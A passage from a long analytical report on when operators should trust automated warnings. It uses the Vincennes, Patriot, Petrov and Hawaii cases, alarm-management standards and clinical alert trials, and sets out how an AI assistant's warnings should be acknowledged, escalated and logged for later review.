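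The "F-14" identification came from a single reading. An operator had selected the airliner on a separate transponder indicator but left the indicator's range setting near the airfield for almost 90 seconds, so the code he saw could have come from a military aircraft on the ground there.

The mistake about altitude is harder to explain. A console operator kept calling out that the plane was descending. The officer advising the captain on air threats passed this on without checking the display in front of him, which would have shown the plane climbing. Navy medical specialists suggested the cause was "scenario fulfillment", in which people who are sure of a story unconsciously distort new data to fit it.

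Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* points to a design fault in Aegis, which had changed the airliner's track number from 4474 to 4131 and given the old number to a distant US Navy jet. The captain asked about 4474 and was told it was descending at 450 knots, which was true of the jet. The 1988 timeline records a track 4474 at 110 nautical miles and 448 knots, about two minutes before the missiles hit. The reused number could explain what the captain was told, but not why the console operator kept reporting a descent. Better training might correct the operator's error, but preventing the confusion over track numbers calls for a software change.

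*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026), a study of how army cadets use machine advice, describes the shootdown as algorithm aversion, saying that Aegis correctly identified a civilian airliner and the crew rejected this. The official inquiry contradicts that account. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote in his endorsement that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify types of aircraft, and that this remained a human judgement. The crew had entered the F-14 label themselves, so they had no correct identification to reject. The system's measurements were correct, but the crew failed to read them. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the inquiry, thought the captain might not have fired if he had relied on the system's data alone.

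The captain had about three minutes and 40 seconds between learning of the possible threat and deciding to fire, and he spent much of that time dealing with the gunboats. He had authority to defend his ship. His superior, on another vessel, agreed to the engagement but told him to warn the aircraft first. The superior had no live data link to check what he was told.

Other people had doubts. An officer on the Vincennes jumped up and said that the plane might be a commercial aircraft, and the captain raised a hand to show he had heard. On USS Sides, a frigate about 18 miles away, the captain judged the plane to be an airliner but didn't pass this on because, according to the Naval History and Heritage Command, he assumed that Aegis gave the Vincennes a better picture than his own. A second opinion from him might have saved the airliner.

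Fogarty recommended no discipline. He asked the Navy to consider putting altitude on the large screens, which could not show it in real time, and to find a way to keep the transponder indicator on the selected aircraft. He also wanted crews to train with simulated airliners present and researchers to study combat stress.

### Patriot: when people and machine make the same mistake

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, the US Army used Patriot batteries mainly against ballistic missiles. On 22 March, a battery's software classified a British Tornado jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The battery's crew fired in what they believed was self-defence, killing both airmen in the jet. American Forces Press Service (2004) reported that a failure of the jet's transponder had contributed to the error. In a second incident, electromagnetic interference produced a false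 ballistic-missile track. A Patriot missile fired at the false track hit a US Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot.

In the Tornado case, a person made the final decision and agreed with the machine. Accounts differ on how long the crew had. The British inquiry, as copied in the forum thread *Gulf Tornado BOI Published (Merged)*, put it at about a minute. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), a US Army review of the system's human factors, gives less than ten seconds. According to The Cove, an Australian Army site, three minutes passed between the classification and the jet's destruction. The British inquiry concluded that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the crew were trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system.

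Commanders responded by putting their launchers on standby, so that somebody could take a second look before firing. Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, describes how this safeguard failed. When the false missile track appeared, an officer at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only for crews to prepare. Because the batteries were in automatic mode, the order caused the first available launcher to fire as soon as it was ready. The officer either did not know this would happen or forgot it under pressure.

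An army board wanted to reprimand the officer for failing to abort the missile in flight. Hawley, a psychologist who led the army's review of Patriot crews' vigilance, thought this unfair because the crews had done what their training and commanders encouraged. Earlier tests had exposed the classification problem, but the crews' training never covered it.

After the second shootdown, the US Air Force, which controlled the batteries' operations, barred them from firing without its specific approval, even in self-defence. An army briefing, described in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), advised manual operation. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, called for more operator control, with changes to software, displays and training. The army later taught crews to question the system's classifications. But crews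 were still not ready to use the added control. In an operational test of updated software, Hawley found that friendly-fire incidents were still all too frequent and that the crews' training was inadequate.

### Petrov: which reasons are on record?

In September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at a Soviet centre that received satellite warnings. The system reported one American missile launch and then four more. He told TIME that the satellites gave the warning "with the highest degree of certainty". Petrov couldn't order a counterattack. His job was to tell his superiors whether the warning was genuine, and they could have rejected his judgement.

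In some accounts, including Keating's *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (2026), Petrov kept the warning from his superiors. But Petrov told the Associated Press that he had reported to his commander that the system was giving false information (*Russian who 'saved the world' recalls his decision as 50/50*, Los Angeles Times, 2015). According to *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment* in Peace Magazine, an alert had already gone automatically to general staff headquarters, and Petrov reached his judgement less than five minutes after the alert began.

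The evidence for his reasons is mostly his own testimony, given years later. The incident stayed secret until the early 1990s, and Peace Magazine reported that the Russian government had neither acknowledged nor denied it. His accounts support the reasons to different degrees:

- **Too few missiles.** His training had led him to expect an all-out attack, and five missiles did not fit. Several accounts give this reason, including WGBH's *Stanislav Petrov, the Man Who Saved the World, Dies at 77* (2017).
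- **A doubtful system.** The satellite system was fairly new, he knew it had flaws, and he didn't fully trust it.
- **No confirmation from ground radar.** He gave this reason in the 2015 interview. But the radar could detect missiles only well after launch, so in the first minutes its silence was weak evidence.
- **Fear of starting a war.** He told TIME in 2015 that he did not want to be responsible for a third world war. The same year, he told the Associated Press that he had had no time to think about that.

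He also spoke of a gut feeling, and put the chance that the warning was real at about 50-50. According to Russia Matters' *In the Thick of It*, the false alarm came from a satellite that registered sunlight on cloud tops as missile launches, and the Soviets rewrote the program afterwards.

At even odds, Petrov's evidence favoured neither conclusion. The better argument for his choice is that wrongly dismissing a real attack would have left his commanders with even less time to respond, while wrongly confirming a false one might have led them to start a nuclear war.

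### What a priority rule depends on

A rule that the human always prevails would have changed nothing at Überlingen or on the Vincennes, where people prevailed and were wrong. It would not have saved the Tornado either, because the Patriot crew accepted the software's classification. A rule of trusting the machine would have saved the Tupolev at Überlingen, but Patriot crews were already in the habit of trusting theirs, and in the Soviet centre the rule would have led the officer to report a false nuclear attack up the chain of command.

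A better rule would depend on how often the machine is right *when it and the operator disagree*. Suppose both answer a yes-or-no question, the machine is right 99% of the time, the operator is right 90% of the time, and their errors are independent. Only the operator is wrong in 9.9% of cases, and only the machine is wrong in 0.9%. The machine is therefore right in 11 of every 12 disagreements, and the operator should normally follow it.

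Now suppose that an unusual situation cuts the software's accuracy to 80% while the operator stays at 90%. The operator alone is wrong in 8% of cases and the software alone in 18%, so the operator is right in about 69% of disagreements. A centre that knows only the software's yearly average would keep following the software, even though it is now less accurate than the operator.

The rarity of real threats also matters. The Defense Science Board counted nine missile engagements in Iraq, among some 41,000 flights by friendly aircraft. Patriot's two wrong shots were fewer than one per 20,000 flights, but 18% of the 11 engagements by American batteries. The board considered the largely automatic procedure suitable for heavy missile attacks, but in this war almost everything in the sky was friendly.

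The calculation above also assumes that the operator has independent evidence. Three people on the Vincennes shared the console operator's belief that the plane was descending, but Crowe noted that they may not have reached it independently. If they were only repeating it, their agreement added no evidence. The captain of USS Sides, by contrast, had his own radar.

An independent check has to test the machine's label as well as what follows from it. The physicist Theodore Postol argued in *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a 'Friendly Fire' Failing* (Los Angeles Times) that Patriot crews had no reason to fire at any aeroplane, because Iraq's air force was grounded. He was right, but the software had labelled the two jets they shot down as missiles, so an order not to shoot aeroplanes might not have saved those jets.

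Operators can gather such evidence only if they have **time**. The Tupolev's crew had 36 seconds and needed to start climbing at once, so a fixed rule was their best protection. If the Patriot crew had waited, the Tornado's changing flight path would probably have corrected the classification. Where a short delay is likely to produce better evidence, a rule should let operators wait, as well as obey or refuse.

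The **harm from each kind of error** determines how sure people need to be. According to course slides from MIT OpenCourseWare (2004), missing a missile could kill thousands of people, while shooting down a friendly aircraft would kill fewer than ten. If the figures are 1,000 and 10, firing reduces expected deaths whenever the chance of a real missile is above about 1%. By that standard, even Patriot's record in Iraq would look acceptable.

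But those figures apply to a ballistic missile carrying a chemical warhead towards a crowded place. The supposed missile in the Tornado case threatened only the battery itself, so the two errors were much closer in severity and the crew needed to be far surer before firing. A centre should therefore set the threshold separately for each type of warning.

### Are four famous cases a fair sample?

Nobody could use these four cases to estimate how often people or machines are right. Three became famous because people died, and one because a nuclear war did not happen. When a pilot correctly follows TCAS or a controller correctly ignores a bad suggestion, there is usually no inquiry or newspaper story.

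The selection distorts Petrov's case most. Since no nuclear attack has ever come, an officer who dismissed every warning without reading it would have been right every time. Russia Matters mentions other false alarms, including one in 1960, when an American radar mistook the rising moon for a Soviet missile, and notes that people still debate how close each one came to disaster. Petrov's success shows that a person can catch such an error, but it is little evidence of how often other duty officers would.

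Even a selected sample can disprove a rule that claims to hold always. One collision after a crew obeyed a controller instead of TCAS refutes "the human always prevails", as one false missile warning does "trust the machine". The cases also show how things can go wrong, such as an operator failing to read a correct display.

Some of these faults also appear in evidence that was not selected for its fame. Identification failures occurred in exercises before the Patriot shootdowns, and the later army test produced similar errors. The near-collision in Japan happened the year before Überlingen, and Japan asked for a clear rule on TCAS when it published its report, eleven days after the disaster, according to MiGFlug. Such tests and near misses are a better basis for a priority rule than the disasters, though measuring how often people follow wrong advice requires controlled experiments.

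### From a collision device to a language model

The TCAS rule works because TCAS has a single, narrow function. It directs pilots to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft, using a few fixed phrases. Engineers can test it in thousands of simulated encounters and count the failures. It coordinates with the device on the other plane, and every crew can learn the same response.

A general language-model assistant has none of these advantages. It may summarise a shift log one minute and recommend a response to a blackout the next, and its accuracy on the first task does not predict its accuracy on the second. A small change in the request can change the answer, and an update from the supplier can make last month's test results obsolete. If the assistant draws on the same faulty readings as the operator's screen, its agreement with the screen is no further evidence that the screen is right.

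Fluent writing can also hide how weak the evidence is. Keating describes a case that CNN reported in September 2026. During the war with Iran, the US military prepared to board a Chinese ship that it believed was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme, based on a false intelligence report by an analyst who had used AI. Military aircraft were already in the air when someone discovered the mistake. Jacquelyn Schneider of Stanford's Hoover Institution told Keating that bad intelligence officers have always failed to question their data, but AI makes it easier to be confident while knowing less about where the data came from.

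CNN's report doesn't explain how the analyst used the AI or how the error came to light. A rule for disagreements might not have helped, because there is no sign that the analyst disagreed with the AI. Requiring a second source before anyone sent aircraft would have been more useful, and would have guarded against errors by both the analyst and the software.

A centre can still give priority to one tested function inside a larger assistant. In the invented grid case, ordinary power-flow software could calculate whether losing Line B would overload Line A, and a language model could put the result into words. Engineers could test the calculation against past days and give it priority under the conditions they had tested. The model's explanation and its recommendation to move 200 megawatts would not get that priority. If the software or the grid's layout changed, the calculation would lose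 its priority until someone repeated the tests.

The operator at 14:02 doesn't need a rule as rigid as the pilots' because there are 20 minutes to investigate. An operator who doubts the warning should first check the meters and rerun the calculation with a separate demand forecast. The latest time to start the move is 14:12. If the operator and the assistant still disagree then, the supervisor should probably order the move as long as it would not overload another line, because an unnecessary move costs money but can be reversed. If the assistant recommended cutting power to a hospital, the supervisor should refuse until independent evidence confirmed the need.

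## What does it mean to acknowledge a warning, and what makes people act on it?

When a grid operator clicks "acknowledge" on a warning about the load on a power line, the message stops flashing but the load does not change. The click doesn't show whether the operator understood the warning, believed it or will act on it. Engineers at chemical plants and refineries have faced this problem for decades and have written detailed rules for how a warning begins, changes and ends.

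### The life cycle of an alarm

The main rules are in ISA-18.2, a standard that the International Society of Automation issued in 2009 and revised in 2016. According to Yokogawa's *Implementing Alarm Management per the ANSI/ISA-18.2 Standard*, it became the basis for the international standard, IEC 62682. ISA-18.2 defines an alarm as an audible or visible signal that alerts the operator to a malfunction, a deviation or an abnormal condition "requiring a response". Under this definition, the 14:02 warning is an alarm because the operator has to make a decision by 14:12. A message that needs no response, such as a note from the same assistant that demand is slightly higher than yesterday, isn't an alarm and belongs in a list that staff can read later.

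Once an alarm exists, it moves between several states.

| State | What it means | What puts the alarm there |
|---|---|---|
| Active, unacknowledged | The condition exists and nobody has recorded seeing it | A measurement crosses its limit |
| Active, acknowledged | The condition still exists, and someone has recorded seeing it | The operator |
| Returned to normal, unacknowledged | The condition ended before anyone acknowledged it | The process itself |
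| Latched | The alarm stays on after the measurement returns to normal, until someone resets it | A setting for alarms that need an inspection or test |
| Shelved | The alarm is silent for a while | The operator |
| Suppressed | The alarm is hidden while certain conditions hold | The control system |
| Out of service | The alarm is out of use, for example during repairs | Maintenance staff |

The third state, in which the problem ends before the operator acknowledges the alarm, is easy to overlook. PyAutomation, a software package that follows this model, keeps such an alarm open until the operator acknowledges it, so the operator knows a problem came and went. AI warnings need the same treatment. If the assistant revises its forecast at 14:06 and its warning disappears, an operator who was on the telephone will not know that the grid came close to its limit, or that the forecast is unstable.

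Shelving and suppression both silence an alarm. An operator who shelves an alarm knows that it is silent, but suppression happens inside the control system, where the operator may not notice it. The OPC Foundation, an industry body that publishes common specifications for control software, explains that both features keep operators from being overwhelmed during alarm "storms" by hiding less severe alarms and those that follow from another alarm.

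An AI assistant that groups or ranks warnings does much the same job as a fixed suppression rule. Engineers can read and debate a fixed rule in advance, but a trained model might hide an alarm today that it would have shown yesterday. Operators should therefore be able to open the list of hidden alarms at any time, and the centre should name some alarms that the assistant may never hide.

None of these states means that the problem has been fixed. *OperAItor* (2026), which tests language-model agents on running a chemical process with 22 alarms, states that acknowledging an alarm neither changes the process nor clears a protective interlock, a mechanism that acts automatically when conditions become dangerous. In that design, alarms can go to a human operator or to the agents, and if an agent acknowledges one, no person has seen it.

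Some control systems already acknowledge alarms automatically. *Cryogenics and purification systems of the ICARUS T600 detector installation at Fermilab* (2025) lists automatic acknowledgement among the alarm features of a particle detector filled with liquid argon. Automatic acknowledgement is harmless for minor alarms, as long as the log doesn't make it look as if a person acknowledged them.

### How many alarms can one operator handle?

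The standards also give rough limits on workload. The trade magazine Chemical Engineering reports that ISA-18.2, IEC 62682 and EEMUA 191, a guide from a British association of equipment users, all put the most an operator can manage over the long term at an average of about 12 new alarms an hour, or 288 a day. It also reports that rates above a few thousand a day are common in chemical plants.

An alarm flood is a period in which alarms arrive faster than the operator can deal with them. The Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE) gives the usual threshold as more than ten alarms in ten minutes, and the flood ends when the rate drops below five in ten minutes. Operators can manage even ten alarms in ten minutes only for a short time, and only if the alarms are simple.

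These figures come largely from the practical experience of the companies that helped write the documents, so they are a starting point rather than a measured limit of human attention. They are also based on the assumption that most alarms need little investigation, whereas the 14:02 warning needed an eight-minute check.

On 24 July 1994, an explosion and fires at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, showed how far alarm rates can exceed the limits in a real emergency. *Human Factors Considerations in Satellite Operation's Human-Computer Interaction Technologies* (2021) reports 275 alarms in the 11 minutes before the explosion. If each sounded in that time, the operators faced one every 2.4 seconds on average, about 25 times the rate that defines an alarm flood.

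The alarm priorities were of little help. The control system classed 87% of the 275 alarms as high priority, or about 239. The EEMUA guide recommends 5%, which would have been about 14. A serious emergency sets off a larger share of high-priority alarms, so some of the difference was to be expected, but nobody can put 239 urgent messages in order while a new one arrives every few seconds.

The alarms also didn't show operators what was wrong. A control valve was shut while the control system showed it as open, according to HSE's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, a summary by Britain's workplace safety regulator. Even if an operator had managed to acknowledge all 275 alarms, they would not have learned that the valve was shut. The screens gave no overview of the process, and staff tried to keep the unit running when they should have shut it down.

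Better alarm design reduces floods but doesn't end them, as ISA (2019) concedes, because one event can set off many alarms at nearly the same moment. An AI assistant could reasonably help here by replacing 40 alarms with a single message naming the likely cause. But a centre that installs an assistant to raise additional warnings should count them against the same limit, because if each operator already gets 12 alarms an hour, every new warning takes attention away from the existing ones.

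### One click, four acts

A person who responds properly to a warning does four things, and a single button can make them hard to tell apart. Suppose the button at 14:02 is labelled "OK".

Seeing means that the warning has reached the operator. Understanding means that the operator could explain that Line A is fine now but would overload after 14:22 if Line B failed. An operator who misses the "if" may look at Line A, find nothing wrong and dismiss the warning as false. Agreeing means judging that the forecast is sound and the response is right. Acting means getting the generation moved.

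A person can hear a warning without understanding it, understand it without agreeing, and agree without acting. An operator may agree with a recommendation but fail to act on it because the supervisor doesn't answer the phone. When an officer on the USS Vincennes voiced his doubt, the captain raised his hand, which showed only that he had heard. People can also act without understanding, as a warning officer in Hawaii did in 2018.

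Industrial software distinguishes acknowledging a warning from acting on it. The OPC Foundation's *Terms and definitions* includes "Confirm" as well as acknowledgement, and operators use it to report that they have taken corrective action. Neither records whether the operator understood the warning or agreed with it. A report of action also doesn't prove that the action worked, which only the readings from Line A can show.

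Asking for four clicks instead of one would not test whether operators understand a warning, because tired operators would soon press all four in a row. Pilots repeat a controller's instruction so that the controller can hear whether they got it right. For the few warnings about problems that could do great harm, the software could similarly ask the operator to pick the equipment at risk from a short list, or to type the time by which someone must act. For everything else, one acknowledgement and one later decision are enough, as long as nobody treats the acknowledgement as the decision.

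### From warning to decision

A warning needs a named recipient, because each person may assume that someone else is dealing with a message sent to the whole room. At the detector near Chicago, one person at a time serves as coordinator and carries a dedicated telephone. Alarms go to that telephone by text and to a short list of experts by email. Critical alarms also go to the laboratory's dispatch centre, where staff have a ranked list of people to call. Non-critical alarms at night wait until business hours, so the coordinator has less reason to ignore a text that arrives overnight.

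The deadline should be worked out backwards from the problem. In the grid case, the move must start by 14:12 and the check takes eight minutes, so someone must begin checking by 14:04. If a warning is marked only "urgent", the operator has to do this arithmetic.

The operator records a **disposition** by the deadline, which is the decision to act on the warning, reject it, defer it or escalate it, and the reason. A deferral needs a new time, because deferring a warning indefinitely amounts to rejecting it without having to justify the rejection.

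If nobody responds to a warning, the software should escalate it automatically. *Instrumentation, Field Network and Process Automation for the Cryogenic System* describes an early example at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, where engineers were testing magnets for the Large Hadron Collider. If an alarm went unacknowledged for more than a minute, the system sent the operator an email or a mobile phone message. If any alarm *lasted* more than a minute, a separate wired signal went to the laboratory's technical control room, and staff there called the person responsible.

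The second signal guards against an operator who clicks and then forgets. An AI warning needs two timers for the same reason. In the grid case, the first could run out at 14:03. If nobody had acknowledged the warning by then, the software would call the second operator and the supervisor, leaving them a minute before the check had to begin. The second timer could run out at 14:10 if the log still held no disposition, even if someone had acknowledged the warning. Every unanswered warning also becomes extra work for the supervisor. If dozens reach the supervisor in a shift, the centre has too many warnings or too few operators, and faster escalation will only shift the overload to the supervisor.

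Finally, someone must be able to cancel the warning. If the operator discovers at 14:09 that the forecast came from a failed meter, the withdrawal has to reach everyone who received the warning, including any plant that has begun to change its output. It should identify the warning it cancels and include instructions for handling steps already taken.

### Hawaii: 38 minutes to withdraw a false alarm

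On 13 January 2018, Hawaii's state emergency agency warned the public that a ballistic missile was on its way. Officials knew almost immediately that the warning was false, but the agency took 38 minutes to send a correction through the same channels.

*False Emergency Alert in Hawaii* (Wiley, 2018) presents the findings of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US communications regulator. The alarm began as an exercise at 8:05 a.m., during a shift change, when the outgoing night supervisor ran an unannounced drill by telephone, pretending to be the US military's Pacific Command. The recording began and ended with "exercise, exercise, exercise" but also contained the sentence "this is not a drill". The day supervisor had misunderstood who was taking part and was not there to supervise.

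Three warning officers heard the recording. The officer at the alert terminal later wrote that he had heard "this is not a drill" but not "exercise", and had believed the threat was real. The FCC could not fully test this account because he refused to be interviewed. At 8:07 he chose the live missile alert from a menu that listed both live and test messages, then clicked "yes" at the prompt "Are you sure that you want to send this Alert?"

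That prompt asked officers to agree but did not check that they understood what they were agreeing to. Its wording was the same for tests and live alerts, and it did not show the text about to go out, so an officer who meant to send a test would have seen the same question as one who meant to warn the whole state.

The officer needed nobody else's approval. In February 2018, 1,030 bodies in the United States, including police departments, sheriffs and county governments, could send public alerts through a national system run by the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA). DHS OIG's *FEMA’s Oversight of the Integrated Public Alert & Warning System (IPAWS)* (2018), a report by the homeland security department's inspector general, explains that FEMA authenticates and delivers these messages but cannot tell whether one is a mistake. Broadcasters and mobile networks had no discretion to question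 the alert either, and every part of the system worked as designed after the officer clicked.

Under the same rule, Hawaii's agency could withdraw its own alert without asking anyone, so the delay must have another explanation. Most of that explanation is in the timeline.

| Time | Minutes | What the agency was doing |
|---|---|---|
| 8:07–8:09 | 2 | Discovering the mistake and telling the governor |
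| 8:09–8:27 | 18 | Informing the military and police, cancelling the alert, telephoning counties and broadcasters, posting on social media |
| 8:27–8:31 | 4 | Choosing a type of message and consulting FEMA |
| 8:31–8:45 | 14 | Writing and sending the correction |

The agency cancelled the alert at 8:12, but this only stopped equipment from passing it on to more people. Cancelling did not remove the message from phones that already had it, or send the all-clear that the public needed to hear, saying the alert was wrong.

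The first public correction came at 8:20, on Facebook and Twitter. The governor shared it four minutes later, and has said he would have done so earlier if he had known his Twitter password. Meanwhile, calls from the public clogged the agency's phone lines.

FEMA accounts for little of the delay. According to DHS OIG, Hawaii's emergency agency first called FEMA at 8:26, got no answer and left a message. It reached someone at 8:30, and the two sides agreed on the type of message within 45 seconds. A state agency official at first described the call as "getting authorization", but FEMA asked for the wording to be changed because Hawaii had needed only advice. State agency staff told the inspectors they knew they didn't need permission but thought it prudent to ask because the first message had been so serious.

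Most of the lost time went on deciding to use the alert system for a correction and then writing it. The agency had a checklist for sending a missile alert but none for retracting one, so although it had the formal authority to correct its mistake at 8:09, it had to invent a procedure first.

McGinnis (2018), in *Hawaii False Missile Alert*, told the Senate that a second officer's approval would have prevented the false alert. This is convincing because the other officers had heard the recording and knew it was an exercise. Requiring a second approval delays a real warning, but only by seconds if both officers are in the room.

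Withdrawing a warning also requires a check, because telling people to leave their shelters during a real attack would be worse than the original mistake. In Hawaii that check was complete by 8:10, when the agency's director spoke to Pacific Command, which already knew there was no missile. The correction went out 35 minutes later.

McGinnis recommended that agencies send corrections over the same systems that carried the false alert, since people who saw the message on their phones may not follow the agency on social media. Hawaii's agency wrote a correction template and began requiring two officers for every alert and test. The Honolulu Star-Advertiser later reported that the agency had also installed a "false alarm function". The FCC adopted rules allowing FEMA and state, local and tribal governments to report false alerts to it, but in June 2026 it was still proposing changes to the national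 alert systems in *Wireless Emergency Alerts; the Emergency Alert System* (2026).

### Copenhagen: better software, the same decisions

In Hawaii, one person acted too readily on a false message. Emergency dispatchers in Copenhagen were too hesitant to act on warnings from an AI system that was often wrong but sometimes detected a dying patient before they did.

*Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2021) reports a randomised trial at the city's emergency medical service from September 2018 to the end of 2019. When someone's heart stops, the dispatcher has to recognise this from the caller's words and then talk the caller through chest compressions. The software listened to calls and estimated the probability of a cardiac arrest every second. Above a set threshold, it could put an alert on the dispatcher's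 main screen, without explaining what in the call had prompted it. Dispatchers could ignore the alert, but those who heeded it were to send an ambulance and a vehicle with a doctor immediately.

For each of the 5,242 eligible calls that the software flagged, a random number determined whether the dispatcher saw the alert or the system recorded it silently. The researchers removed the false alarms and certain other calls, such as those where someone had already begun resuscitation, which left 654 confirmed cardiac arrests.

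| | Alert shown (318 calls) | Alert hidden (336 calls) |
|---|---|---|
| Dispatcher recognised the arrest | 93.1% | 90.5% |
| Average time to recognition | 1.72 minutes | 1.70 minutes |
| Dispatcher began resuscitation instructions | 64.8% | 61.9% |

None of these differences was statistically significant. Yet across all the calls it processed, the software found 85.0% of cardiac arrests, against 77.5% for the dispatchers, and in the group that saw alerts it was about 20 seconds faster.

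Blomberg and colleagues concluded that dispatchers had not complied with the alerts, and wished they had given the dispatchers more training. But the dispatchers also had good reason to doubt the alerts, because about 82% were false.

The more useful figure is the software's accuracy when the dispatcher had not already reached the same conclusion, which was about 3.4% (54 of 1,573 alerts). Dispatchers in the two groups missed 54 arrests that the software had flagged, and the other 1,519 alerts were false alarms on calls to which they had sent less than a full cardiac-arrest response. The estimate is rough, because a dispatcher might send a full response without recognising the arrest. Still, a dispatcher who overrode the software would have been right about 29 times in 30, and would have learned from experience to keep overriding it.

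Ignoring the alerts was not necessarily the best policy. Obeying all of them would have meant about 28 extra full responses for each additional cardiac arrest found, and would have increased the number of ambulances sent out by 2.7%. A city with spare ambulances might accept that, but in a city without them it might delay help to other patients. The service should make this choice in advance, since a dispatcher in the middle of a call can't see the combined effect of all the extra responses.

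A less demanding first response would make the choice easier. Under the protocol, dispatchers could only ignore the alert or send a full response. They could instead have asked the caller once more whether the patient was breathing normally, which takes seconds and might have settled many of the disagreements.

The trial also does not rule out a modest benefit. Its planned size was based on a difference of ten percentage points, but dispatchers without alerts already recognised 90.5% of the arrests, so the largest possible improvement was 9.5 points. A rough calculation from the published counts gives a 95% range from about two points worse to seven points better with alerts. Dispatchers may also have learned from the alerts and become better at calls without them, which would have narrowed the gap between the groups.

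### Sepsis: did the prompt response save lives?

Hospitals have tried similar warnings for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that doctors try to treat early with antibiotics. Epic, a supplier of electronic patient records, makes a widely used sepsis model. At one large US health system, staff acknowledged only 13% of the model's alerts in 2023, according to *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*.

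A nurse can treat a patient without clicking on a message, so that figure doesn't prove that staff neglected the other 87% of patients. But staff had little reason to click. *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism* reports that in a test on 38,455 hospital stays, the model caught 33% of sepsis cases, and only 12% of its alerts were correct. Its apparent success in picking out high-risk patients also fell from 87% to 63% when researchers used only data from before clinicians suspected sepsis. Evidently, many of its correct warnings came when staff already suspected sepsis.

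The best-known success is TREWS, the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System, which Johns Hopkins University developed with nurses and intensive-care doctors. In 2022 Adams and colleagues published a study of 6,877 sepsis patients at five hospitals. After adjustment for differences between the patients, mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower (95% confidence interval 1.7 to 5.1) when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours than when confirmation came later or not at all. This is a relative reduction of 18.7%, which implies about 14 deaths per 100 patients instead of about 18.

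In this observational study, clinicians were not randomly assigned to respond quickly or slowly. Those who responded quickly may have had quieter wards, more experience or patients whose illness was easier to recognise, any of which could lower mortality even if the alert had no effect. Researchers could adjust only for the differences they measured. The study also compared prompt and slower responses to the same system, so it cannot show how many patients would have died without TREWS.

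An alert saves lives only if it changes what people do and that change helps patients. The Copenhagen trial tested the first condition and found that showing people an alert had no clear effect on what they did. In the TREWS study, which tested the second, patients did better when people responded promptly, though not necessarily because of the response.

A randomised trial in Thailand had more encouraging results for the first link. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention*, a 2025 review, reports that 68% of sepsis patients in the trial received antibiotics within an hour of reaching the emergency department when staff had machine-learning alerts, compared with about 60% under ordinary care. Only three of the review's 11 studies measured what happened in practice after hospitals began using the alerts. The rest mainly tested how well the models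 predicted sepsis.

The results probably differ partly because there was more room for improvement in Thailand. About 40% of patients under ordinary care there were not receiving antibiotics within the hour, and an alert could still help many minutes after a patient arrived. In Copenhagen, dispatchers missed fewer than 10% of the arrests that the software flagged, and an alert gave them a head start of only about 20 seconds.

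Before operators see any alerts, an operations centre can measure how much the alerts could help. It can run the assistant silently for a few months, as the Copenhagen researchers did with their control group, and count the correct warnings that came before staff had noticed the problem and early enough for someone to act.

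## What must the record of a warning contain, and whom must it reach?

The Copenhagen researchers could calculate how often their software was right because it had recorded every alert, including those it hid from dispatchers. A log holding only the times of warnings and clicks would not have let them do so, and would be of little use to an investigator who has to find out months later whether a warning was correct, what the operator could see of it and why nobody acted.

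Even a complete record of a warning can fail if it stays where nobody with the power to act will read it. That appears to have happened before the missile strike on a school in Minab, Iran, on 28 February 2026.

### What an investigator needs months later

Phiri (2026), in *Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval*, gives the example of a clinician who overrides a high-confidence AI recommendation. Six months later, the organisation may need to show what the clinician saw, what confidence score the software gave, which model version produced the recommendation, what else the clinician knew, and whether it was still possible to intervene. Phiri, writing on a discussion forum run by the European Commission, believes that many organisations could show that an override took place but far fewer could show the rest. Phiri offers no survey data to support this.

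Royce Priem, replying to Phiri, pointed out that some of this evidence exists only at the moment of decision. A hospital can look up in September which software version it had installed in March, but not what was on a screen or whether an action was still reversible, unless the software saved those facts at the time.

The record needs to include the assistant's output word for word, because a language model may give a different answer if someone asks the same question again. It should also include the data the assistant received, any documents it retrieved and the assistant's version number.

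The record needs the assistant's stated confidence so that the centre can check its calibration. Of 100 warnings given with 80% confidence, about 80 should prove correct. The count has to include warnings that nobody acted on, but those that led to action are harder to judge. If the operator moves the 200 megawatts, the predicted overload can't happen, so a correct warning may look wrong. Engineers can check such a warning by rerunning the calculation later with the real demand and without the move.

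The record should also show who saw the warning, when they saw it, and what they could have done about it. Someone who first sees a message one minute before the deadline has much less authority in practice than someone who sees it ten minutes before. The record should include any dissent, with the dissenter's name and the time. On the USS Vincennes, a log showing only the captain's decision would have left out the doubt that one officer voiced.

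### The full entry for 14:02

The grid operator's log could look like this at the end of the afternoon. The names and figures are invented, like the rest of the example.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Warning | Raised at 14:02 by the AI assistant |
| Text | "If Line B fails, Line A will exceed its limit by 14:22. Move 200 MW of generation from the north to the city." |
| Forecast | Line A at 103% of its limit after the loss of Line B; stated confidence 80% |
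| Software | Assistant version 4.2; grid layout loaded at 13:55 |
| Data received | Failure check of 14:00 (Line A at 96%); demand forecast of 13:45; meter readings of 14:01, except Substation 7, last read at 13:50 |
| On the screen | Warning, recommendation and confidence. Age of the readings one click away. Switching options not shown |
| Sent to | Operator's desk and supervisor's desk |
| Seen by | Jensen, operator, acknowledged 14:03; Ortiz, supervisor, opened 14:06 |
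| Time limits | Start checking by 14:04; start any move by 14:12 |
| Options | Accept, change the amount, switch lines, reject, or pass up to the coordinator. The assistant cannot move generation itself |
| Checks | 14:04, telephoned Substation 7: flow close to the old reading. 14:06, tested switching Line C: would overload a transformer. 14:08, tested the move against other failures: no new overload |
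| Dissent | 14:09, Malik, second operator: the forecast ran high on the last two afternoons, so wait for the next one at 14:12 |
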